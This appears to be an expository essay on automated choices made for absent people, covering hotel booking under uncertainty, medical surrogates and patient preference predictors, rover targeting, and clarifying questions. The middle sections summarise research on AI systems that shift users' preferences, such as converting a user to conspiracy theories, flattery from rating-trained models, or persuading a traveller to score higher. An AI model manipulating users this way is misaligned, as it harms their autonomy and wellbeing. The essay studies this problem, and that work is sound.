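C has the smallest maximum regret as long as the drift can't exceed about 0.32, and B does if it can. With no limit on drift, the best guarantee is that B will be at most 45 points worse than the best hotel, which was already guaranteed before she answered.

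The software should therefore store each answer with its date. If she says that w is 0.6 and it can move by at most 0.02 a day, C is certain to remain the best hotel for a week and the minimax regret choice for 16 days. Booking a second, cancellable room in D would protect her against changes in w as well as uncertainty about it, if she can be reached in time to choose between the two.

The average weight, by contrast, changes only if the drift has a predictable direction. If w is equally likely to drift up or down by the same amount, its average is still 0.6 and C is still the best booking on average. If travellers' weights typically fall by 0.2 between booking and landing, the software should use an average w of 0.4 and book D.

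Psychologists have found that some shifts in preference are predictable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risk. People also tend to plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, but to prefer the lesser one once it is immediately available. A designer could correct for such shifts, but only with data on how people's choices change between the instruction and the action.

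### Answers that people revise

Researchers can measure how often people change an answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependants, years on the waiting list and years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, in a new order and layout so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

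The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The 10% error rate in the earlier noise example is therefore realistic, at least for hard moral questions put to people with no medical training. The analysis gives little evidence about hotel bookings or about changes over months.

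Some of this inconsistency may be more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many participants relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, in which case an analyst should prefer the early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the analyst should prefer the late ones. The analyst can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

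The same problem can arise in an interview with the traveller. Suppose she first says that she prefers A to D, which implies that w is at least 0.5. A few questions later she says that she prefers B to C, which implies that w is at most about 0.455, so no single w fits both answers. If she has changed her mind, the second answer should count and the software should book D, but if she misread the second question, it should book C. Escamocher and colleagues' method of counting mistakes gives a tie, because any w below 0.455 or above 0.5 contradicts exactly one answer. The software can break the tie by asking whether she still prefers A to D.

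Many elicitation procedures make no allowance for preferences that change during the process. Boutilier and colleagues' programs relied on correct answers, as does a more recent doctoral thesis, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023). It develops questions for sorting options into good and bad, and postulates that the answers are "reliable, non contradictory and not subject to revision". Ersek Uyanık acknowledges that real decision makers often fail to meet this condition. Two examples can't show how common the assumption is, but they do show that it is still made despite decades of evidence against it.

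An example from the thesis shows what can go wrong. An analyst needs to know the most a student would pay for a second-hand car. The student has already said that €16,000 is satisfactory and €19,000 is not. When the analyst asks about the midpoint, €17,500, the student accepts it. He then rejects €18,250 and accepts €17,875, and the analyst settles on a limit of €18,000.

Suppose that after the first question he decides that he can't afford more than €17,000. He would reject €18,250 and then €17,875, and the procedure would stop with a limit between €17,500 and €17,875. It never returns to prices below €17,500, because he has already accepted that figure. One of the three cars that the method classes as good costs €17,537, which is more than he is now willing to pay. Ersek Uyanık suggests showing the decision maker some of the model's classifications and starting another round if he rejects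 any. This would catch the mistake, but the student has to be there to see the classifications.

### Letting old answers fade

If people really change their minds, a program can give recent answers more weight than old ones. For example, each answer's weight might shrink by 10% whenever a new one arrives. The total weight of a long series of answers is then only about ten times that of the latest, so the program responds to a change of mind fairly quickly, but it also has less evidence to average out mistakes.

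Kárný (2013), in *Automated Preference Elicitation for Decision Making*, wants software to update its account of a person's preferences without a human analyst. He represents preferences as an ideal probability distribution that gives high probability to the combinations of decisions and results the person would like. The software picks the strategy whose predicted results are closest to this ideal. It also learns from past decisions and their results, and revises the ideal as it goes.

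One of Kárný's tools is a forgetting factor φ between 0 and 1, which pulls a belief back towards a reference belief:

new belief ∝ (old belief)^φ × (reference belief)^(1 − φ)

The traveller, for example, has said that she prefers A to D. Allowing for a 10% chance of error, the software assigns a 90% probability to w being at least 0.5. The reference belief is that all values of w are equally probable. If φ is 0.9 and the software applies the formula once a week, that 90% probability falls to 88% after one week and 68% after ten.

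C is still the best booking on average after ten weeks, so forgetting hasn't changed the choice. But it has raised the value of asking her again whether w is at least 0.5 from 3 points in the first week to about 9.5 in the tenth, assuming she answers correctly. A device that can reach her occasionally could use this value to decide when to ask.

In Kárný's method, the person specifies a set of most desired values for each aspect of the results, and these sets stay the same. The traveller might specify a price below $100 and a walk of under ten minutes. If the software can't achieve both, it could revise its description of the ideal, but it couldn't account for her deciding she would prefer a 20-minute walk. Since it learns from decisions and their results, it also couldn't detect a change in her preferences that affected neither.

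### When the device changes what the person wants

Forgetting old answers helps a device deal with preferences that change anyway, but the device can also cause changes. Questions alone can shift the preferences people state, as decision-aiding analysts have long argued. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives a recent example from AI training, where developers use people's comparisons to teach a system what to do. Participants compared paths, and researchers reworded the question to favour one of two theories of how people make such comparisons. The wording affected the answers, though in this experiment it did not push them towards the intended theory.

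Causing such changes can help a device that acts repeatedly meet its objective. Suppose the software books the traveller a room every week and is designed to maximise the satisfaction she reports. With w at 0.6, C gives her 68 points a week. If the software persuaded her to stop caring about closeness, her satisfaction with the same room would rise to 100. Even if her annoyance at the persuasion lowered her satisfaction by 100 points in total, the extra 32 points a week would make up for it by the fourth week.

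Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem with an extended Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world, their model keeps track of the person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates what happens. An action can change both:

next state and next θ ~ T(· | current state, current θ, action)

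Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person might reach. In that case, the designers have to choose which R_θ to use to evaluate each step, because the mathematics doesn't determine the choice.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure is then worth 100. Three common objectives deal with Bob in different ways:

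- Real-time reward judges each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over three steps, exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that looks far enough ahead will convert him.
- Final reward judges every step by the preferences he ends up with. Converting him is then the best policy even if there is only one step, because his original objection doesn't count.
- Initial reward judges every step by the preferences he started with. This protects Bob if he starts out uninterested. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and even win him back if he loses interest.

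Carroll and colleagues argue that existing AI systems roughly follow these objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time resemble real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble final reward, which may help explain why they flatter. Systems are closer to initial reward when developers first learn what a user wants and then train the system on that fixed record.

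These comparisons depend on simplifications, and the numbers in the examples were chosen to make a point. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies to a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is certain and permanent. If her long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

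A short horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes some reasons to influence people but also leaves out some of the harm this does. A news site that looks only one click ahead will offer clickbait to get the next click, even though readers then trust the site less. Over a longer horizon, the lost trust would count against clickbait.

### When the chosen option changes the person

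An option can change a person's preferences without any persuasion. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it. If the assistant follows his initial wishes, it will push him into a life he will want to leave.

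Regret can't handle such cases, because it compares all the hotels under the same w. If every hotel leads to its own w, there may be no single w to use.

Suppose the traveller stays for a month. In C she would get used to the journey and her w would become 0.7, so she would value C at 76 and D at 34. In D she would get used to living next door to her work and her w would become 0.3, so she would value D at 66 and C at 44. Whichever hotel the software booked, she would say afterwards that it had chosen well. If her w instead became 0.3 in C and 0.7 in D, she would be sorry whichever hotel it booked, as Derek is.

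Some evidence suggests that the first pattern is common. Kanwal and Tran report that people often value an option more highly after choosing it and a rejected one less, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A device is also most likely to lack clear instructions in these cases. If a traveller says she is happy with the room, that may therefore be rather weak evidence that the software was right to book it.

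### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who is worried about her health and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The assistant could follow the preferences she had when she gave the first instruction, those she has when she asks for the food, those she will have when she looks back, or some weighting of the three.

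One reason to follow the instruction is that she gave it deliberately, perhaps because she knew she would be tempted. It is also the only one of the four that an unattended device has on record. The most serious objection is that people change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

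The user will eat the food or sleep in the room, so overriding the preferences she has when the device acts seems disrespectful. But those preferences may reflect temporary hunger more than anything she cares about, and a device that acts repeatedly can score higher by making them easier to satisfy. An unattended device also has to guess what they are.

Alice knows what the choice was actually like only in hindsight, but her later view may be a product of the choice. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, she will approve of what it did, although she would have been horrified at the start. The more a device can influence someone, the less that person's later approval can justify what it did.

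The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, favours taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves, which avoids giving any one self complete control. For the traveller whose w is 0.6 at take-off and 0.3 on landing, weighting the two selves equally gives average scores of 56.25 for B, 56 for C, 54 for D and 50 for A, so the software books B.

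The result in this example depends on the weights, since the software books C if her take-off preferences get more than about 52% of the weight, and D if they get less than about 43%. A harder problem is that the average, like minimax regret, also depends on the scale. Measuring both sets of preferences in points of low price, by dividing her utilities at each time by w, gives D the highest average. Measuring both in points of closeness, by dividing by 1 − w, gives C the highest average. The analyst who sets the scale can thus change the result, even if everyone agrees on the weights.

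### What the alternatives give up

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The other five try in various ways to limit the device's influence or to justify it:

| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the device | Any help in improving her preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, but the device may not alter how they develop | In most of the examples, any action at all |
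| Myopic reward | Those she has at that step, ignoring all later steps | Planning, without removing every reason to influence her |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Neutrality about what she ought to want |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Any action that makes things worse by the standards of one of them |

ParetoUD, which they propose themselves, has two parts. First, a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every θ the person might reach:

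expected reward of the policy under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

The device must then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one.

This is close to Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo until something is better under every candidate. Suppose the software already holds a room in A, which is worth 50 to the traveller, and her w could be 0.6 or 0.3. B is worth 60 if w is 0.6 and 52.5 if it is 0.3, so it beats A in both cases. C is worth only 44 when w is 0.3, and D only 42 when w is 0.6, so the software switches to B. If w could also be 0.1, B would be worth only 47.5 at that value, and the software would have to stay with A.

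The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the software holds no room and every hotel is better than a night at the airport, all four pass the first test. The second test removes A, which is worse than B at both weights, leaving B, C and D.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD will often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues concede that it may and suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers should ask whether to build it. Kanwal and Tran also claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but this is true only of the first test. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, keeping A passes the first test but fails the second because B is better.

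Their own proposal accepts that devices will influence people and tries to limit how. A system should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One limits the conflict it may cause between her short-term wants and her longer-term commitments. Another limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events when she judges it by her final preferences:

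dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by θ at the end ≤ a tolerance ε

By itself, the second constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist is satisfied with how he became one, so the system that converted him meets the constraint. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and a requirement that people's beliefs stay grounded in evidence. The model would have to rely mainly on these limits to rule out cases like Bob's, and someone has to set them. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch and have not tested it on people.

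Before take-off, the traveller can specify which changes in her preferences the software should take into account. She might want it to allow for tiredness but ignore the influence of an airline magazine that praises expensive hotels. Since the software can't ask her how she feels, she could tie the instruction to something it can observe, such as treating w as 0.3 if the flight lands after midnight. The software would then book D if the flight lands late and C otherwise. This covers only the changes she foresees. For the rest, the software still needs a limit on how far her preferences could change.

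## Evidence on what is lost by not asking

The losses in the hotel example came from made-up scores and weights. To measure actual losses, researchers have made choices on other people's behalf and compared them with what those people wanted, or with what happened when asking was allowed. Most of these tests count mismatches, where the choice differed from the one the person would have made. A mismatch can matter very little if it is between two similar phones, or a great deal if it is between two treatments.

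### How well relatives guess

Funer and Hempeler discuss the most serious version of the problem in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), citing studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults could not make their own decisions when key choices came up. Many patients have no advance directive, a document recording which treatments they would want, and the directives that exist are often too vague to settle the case. In most US states, doctors then turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who has to choose what the patient would have chosen.

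An unconscious patient can't confirm whether her surrogate is right about what she would want. Researchers therefore describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still speak, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to guess her answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left her in a coma for a few months and she can't breathe without a machine. The researchers ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

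Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, combined the results of 16 studies that compared surrogates' guesses with patients' own answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between treatment and no treatment. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

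Agreement differs widely between situations, which the average does not show. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of those studies, with 60 pairs, it ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

According to Shalowitz and colleagues, surrogates did no better when the patient had picked them or had talked to them about her wishes. In two small studies in the dementia review, however, surrogates guessed better if they had discussed the patient's preferences with her, or had listened to her explain her values to a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, also cites evidence that earlier discussions may not make surrogates much more accurate, and seem only to make them less likely to say that they don't know.

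These studies can't show how surrogates perform at a real bedside. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse there, because they are under stress and have to absorb medical facts quickly. But no surrogate could be expected to reach 100% accuracy, since the kidney experiment showed that people don't always give the same answer twice.

### Giving everyone the popular answer

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried using the same rule for every patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. They took this rule from surveys of the American public. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

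Because the rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, its accuracy is the share of patients who gave that answer. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On average, surrogates who knew the patient personally did no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

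A weakness of the test is that many scenarios described recovery only as "unlikely", so Shalowitz and colleagues had to decide what the rule would predict. They had it predict refusal whenever the description was negative and acceptance whenever it was positive, which is reasonable but looser than a rule about a 1% chance.

The results of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* help to explain why a crude rule can do so well. Its 200 pairs considered four choices after an imaginary stroke. Each involved tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The last two choices were between tPA and joining a medical trial, either a standard one or an adaptive one, whose design can change as results come in. The figures below follow from the published answers:

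| Choice | Patients who gave the more popular answer | Surrogates who guessed correctly | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 0.18 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 90.5% | 87% | 0.07 |
| tPA or a standard trial | 78.5% | 74% | 0.11 |
| tPA or an adaptive trial | 58% | 49% | −0.02 |

Kappa measures how far the two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

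κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A measure of agreement that corrects for chance is 1 if surrogates are always right and 0 if their guesses are unrelated to the patients' answers. For the first choice, nearly all patients and surrogates said yes to tPA, so unrelated answers would have agreed 95.1% of the time, only slightly less than the actual 96%.

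The surrogates seem to have known little about how their own patient differed from others. This hardly mattered when almost all patients wanted the same thing, but when patients were split, surrogates did no better than chance. A rule that always predicted the most common answer would have been more accurate than the surrogates on all four choices. The comparison favors the rule because the most common answer is taken from the same patients used to test it, but the first two majorities are so large that any other sample would probably have shown them too.

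The rule is wrong about different people, though. Five of the 200 patients would have refused tPA. Their surrogates identified one of them, and the rule would have missed all five. Such a rule always gives people with unusual views the wrong treatment, however high its average accuracy.

### Instructions that others override

A written directive should remove the guesswork, provided that people follow it. In October 2026, HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reported on a survey in which 5,965 people read descriptions of seriously ill older patients and recommended what the surrogate should do. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues, who ran it, varied the descriptions at random. The table gives the share of patients for whom participants recommended life-sustaining treatment:

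| The patient's directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Asks for life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Asks for comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

A directive asking for treatment made a difference of 25 to 27 percentage points, but participants would still have overridden it for 59% of the patients with dementia. They would have overridden requests for comfort care far less often. They may have thought dementia had changed what the patient would want, or they may have put their own values first. The patients were fictitious, so the survey doesn't show how often real surrogates override a directive.

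A device that applied the directive literally would avoid this kind of error. But it would also apply a directive that the patient had stopped believing in years ago, a change that a relative might know about.

### Predicting from data about the patient

A patient preference predictor is a statistical model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want, and then look for patterns. According to Funer and Hempeler, doctors could use the prediction to inform their discussion with the surrogate, as a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

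*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first patient preference predictor trained with machine learning. It uses data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing, each on people left out of the model's training.

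Demographic facts alone were enough to predict people's answers more accurately than their partners did. But the best model was still wrong about nearly three people in ten, on a single question about an imagined emergency. Its accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the most popular answer was. If 65% of the participants had wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would have been right 65% of the time without any data about the person.

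*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats a common complaint about predictors of this kind, that treatment should depend on the patient's own values rather than on her age, race or income. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version, which they call the P4. They would train a large language model further on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts and medical records, so that doctors could ask it what she would have wanted.

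Earp and colleagues haven't yet finished and tested their own prototype. They point out that two developers of the Swiss predictor, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier called it overly optimistic to expect a P4 to overcome the weaknesses of language models soon. They also cite a study in which a language model used interviews with people to predict their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. Those were not medical decisions, and a long interview, which is itself a form of asking, is a far better source than most people's emails.

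Another experiment gives some idea of how many answers a model needs. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers were generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the answers it had not seen. In a separate test, it was right 53% of the time after seeing five sample answers, hardly better than with none, and 64% after seeing ten. Further examples made little difference.

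GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may need fewer examples. The synthetic patients may have been too easy to predict. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* warns that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether a model could predict the choices of individual patients whose preferences differ.

Earp and colleagues explain why no predictor can be fully checked on the patients it is meant for. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and she can't confirm the prediction when it is made. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind, so her approval doesn't establish what she would have said before. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing relatives and predictors on the same imaginary scenarios. They also suggest studying people who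 are close to losing capacity and recording their wishes shortly beforehand, which would come much nearer to the real decision.

### A prediction is not consent

Funer and Hempeler rank a directive above any prediction for two reasons. The first is that a directive is direct evidence of what the patient thinks, whereas a predictor infers her view from other people's answers or from things she wrote for other purposes. The second is that directives are, in a phrase they quote from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient makes a decision when she signs a directive, just as she does when she consents in person, but she makes none when somebody predicts her choice. This objection would hold even if a predictor were never wrong.

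Letting the hotel software choose is easier to justify than letting a predictor choose, because the traveller told the software to book a room. Even if it guesses w badly, it is carrying out her instruction. A patient who has never heard of predictors has given no such instruction. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people say in their directives whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. They would then be consenting to a method, much as the traveller does when she approves a rule before her flight.

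Earp and colleagues mention another proposal, in which a predictor drafts a directive while the person is still well, and she corrects and signs it. The prediction then serves as a query to her. She doesn't have to write the directive from scratch, and the result is her own decision, though a sensible-sounding draft might steer her.

The objection is much weaker when there is no directive, because a relative's guess isn't consent either. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors might help in these cases. Part of their complaint is that developers should put more work into helping people write directives, so that fewer patients need a prediction.

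*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported using a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what she would have chosen. Many thought surrogates' control over how the decision was made should take priority even over the patient's preferences. Some feared that hospitals might use predictions to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minorities. The sample is too small to tell us much about how common support is among surrogates in general, but the reasons participants gave are still useful.

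### One phone out of 191

The closest test to the hotel problem comes from a thesis by Nunes, who built a program that picks one product using preferences its user has typed in. *An Automated Decision Maker with User-centric Principles* describes how users write statements such as "I need", "I prefer" or "I don't accept" and rank them by importance.

The program first removes dominated options and those that break a firm requirement. In the running example, Bob is choosing among six apartments and won't accept one beyond zone 2 of the city's underground, which rules out one. For each pair of remaining options, the program then works out how much worse one is than the other on every attribute and adds up these shortfalls, weighting them according to the user's priorities.

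Finally, it adjusts the totals to imitate two habits that psychologists have observed. One is extremeness aversion, a reluctance to choose an option that gives up a lot on one attribute to gain on another. The other is trade-off contrast, a tendency to judge a trade-off by comparing it with those the other options offer.

In the hotel example, extremeness aversion would count against C and D, which are very good on one criterion and very bad on the other. Many travellers may choose this way, but it would be a mistake for one who cared only about price. Both habits also make the choice between two hotels depend on which other hotels are on the list, as minimax regret does.

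*Evaluating our Approach with a User Study* describes how Nunes tested the program on 35 volunteers in Brazil. They imagined they were buying a mobile phone and spent an average of 15 minutes learning the system and entering their preferences. The program then picked one of 191 phones. Participants saw its choice and up to four runners-up, and could look at the rest. They rated the result and named the phone they would have chosen themselves.

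They were pleased with the program. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 5.97 for the quality of its choices, 5.86 for trust and 5.43 for their confidence that the phone was the best one for them. Yet only 26.47% would have picked the same phone, and only 52.54% would have picked any of the phones on the shortlist. (These figures fit 9 and 18 people out of 34, if the second is a misprint for 52.94%.)

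A device that bought the program's first choice would have bought the user's favourite phone only about one time in four. A phone picked at random would have matched about once in 191 attempts, so the typed preferences contained a lot of information. Letting the user pick from the shortlist would have doubled the device's number of matches.

The study doesn't measure how much worse the program's choice would have been for participants when it differed from their own. About 83% of participants agreed, at least somewhat, that they would accept the program's choice if given the opportunity. This means many of the phones they would not have picked must have been good enough. The match rate may be too high, because participants saw the program's choice before naming their own. They were also volunteers from the researchers' contacts, and nobody spent any money.

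Some participants wrote that they preferred X to Y, meaning that they also preferred both to everything else, but the program inferred only that X was better than Y. Others asked for 32 GB of memory, and the program counted 64 GB as worse. One participant set a firm requirement that eliminated most of the phones she would otherwise have liked.

Several people disagreed with the choice but said they understood it. When they saw a phone with a feature they disliked, they realised they had forgotten to mention it. A longer questionnaire might have caught some of these omissions, but people often remembered what they wanted only when they saw a particular phone.

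Nunes also showed participants an explanation of why the phone was chosen. Their confidence in the choice rose from 5.43 to 5.80, a statistically significant increase, although the phone was the same. Perceived quality and trust rose less, and those increases were not significant.

### Rocks between two messages

When the Curiosity rover finishes a drive on Mars, it is in a place nobody on Earth has seen yet. It has to send pictures home and wait for commands, often until the next day, before its laser instrument can examine a rock that scientists have picked. During this wait, NASA's AEGIS software chooses a rock without their input.

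The scientists state their preferences in advance as properties that a computer can measure in a picture. AEGIS finds the outlines of rocks in navigation camera images and measures features such as size, brightness and shape. It then ranks the rocks by how well they fit the scientists' profile and points the laser at the best one. The profile has the same role as w in the hotel example, except that the scientists can change it whenever they are in contact with the rover.

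In a 2017 *Science Robotics* paper on the first year of routine use, Raymond Francis and colleagues found that AEGIS hit the kind of material the scientists had asked for about 93% of the time. They estimated that pointing the laser blindly would have done so about 24% of the time. At least by this measure, stating a preference beforehand recovered most of what the scientists would otherwise have lost by being out of contact.

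The measure is generous because it records whether the rock was of the right kind, not whether the scientists would have picked it from the picture. Something unusual in the scene may not fit the profile. But a poor choice does little harm, because the scientists can look at the images the next day and order another measurement before the rover moves on.

### Agents that may ask

Software agents built on language models often get incomplete instructions. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what such agents lose when they can't ask questions. They had agents write fixes for real software bug reports. Some agents got the full report, some had to work from a shortened version with details missing, and some got the shortened version but could question a simulated user who had the full report.

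Agents that asked did up to 74% better than agents that had to proceed without asking. This gain is relative, so an agent that repaired 20% of the faults without asking would have repaired up to about 35% by asking. When the agents did ask, they generally got useful information. Their main weakness was telling incomplete reports from complete ones, and an agent that doesn't notice that information is missing will guess even when somebody is available to answer.

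The experiment isolates the effect of asking because the same agent faces the same fault with and without a chance to ask. The setup also favours asking, because the missing details existed and the simulated user could supply them at once. A real user may be slow to reply or may never have thought about the point. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones repair far more faults, so the size of the gain may have changed.

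### What makes the loss large or small

The average loss from choosing without asking has two parts:

average loss = chance of a wrong choice × average cost of a wrong choice

The chance of a wrong choice depends mostly on how much people's preferences differ and how much the device knows about the person. If nearly everybody wants the same thing, asking can do harm. Suppose patients misunderstand a question 10% of the time and doctors act on whatever they say. Asking would then lead to the wrong treatment for 10% of patients, for either choice below. When the choice is between tPA and no treatment, giving everyone tPA would be wrong for only 2.5%. When it is between tPA and the adaptive trial, giving everyone the more popular option would be wrong for 42%.

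The amount of information a device has matters less than whether that information is relevant. Life partners predicted a person's wishes less accurately than a model that used only demographic data. AEGIS uses a very short description of what its scientists want, but the scientists wrote it for the task and can correct it after seeing the results.

The harm from a wrong choice depends on the stakes and on whether anybody can reverse it. Nunes's program failed to pick the user's favourite phone about 74% of the time, while surrogates guessed wrong about what patients wanted about 32% of the time. The program's higher error rate does not mean that the phone buyers were worse off than the patients, because most of them would have accepted the phone and a shop might have exchanged it.

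Doctors who start a treatment can usually stop it later, but they can't undo a death that follows from withholding it. This favours treating first when a patient's wishes are unknown but may still be learned, for example because she may wake up or her family may find a directive. The argument is weaker for a patient in a permanent coma whose family has already searched her papers, because waiting would bring no new information. If she is one of the many people who would not want to live that way, each further week of treatment also goes against her wishes.
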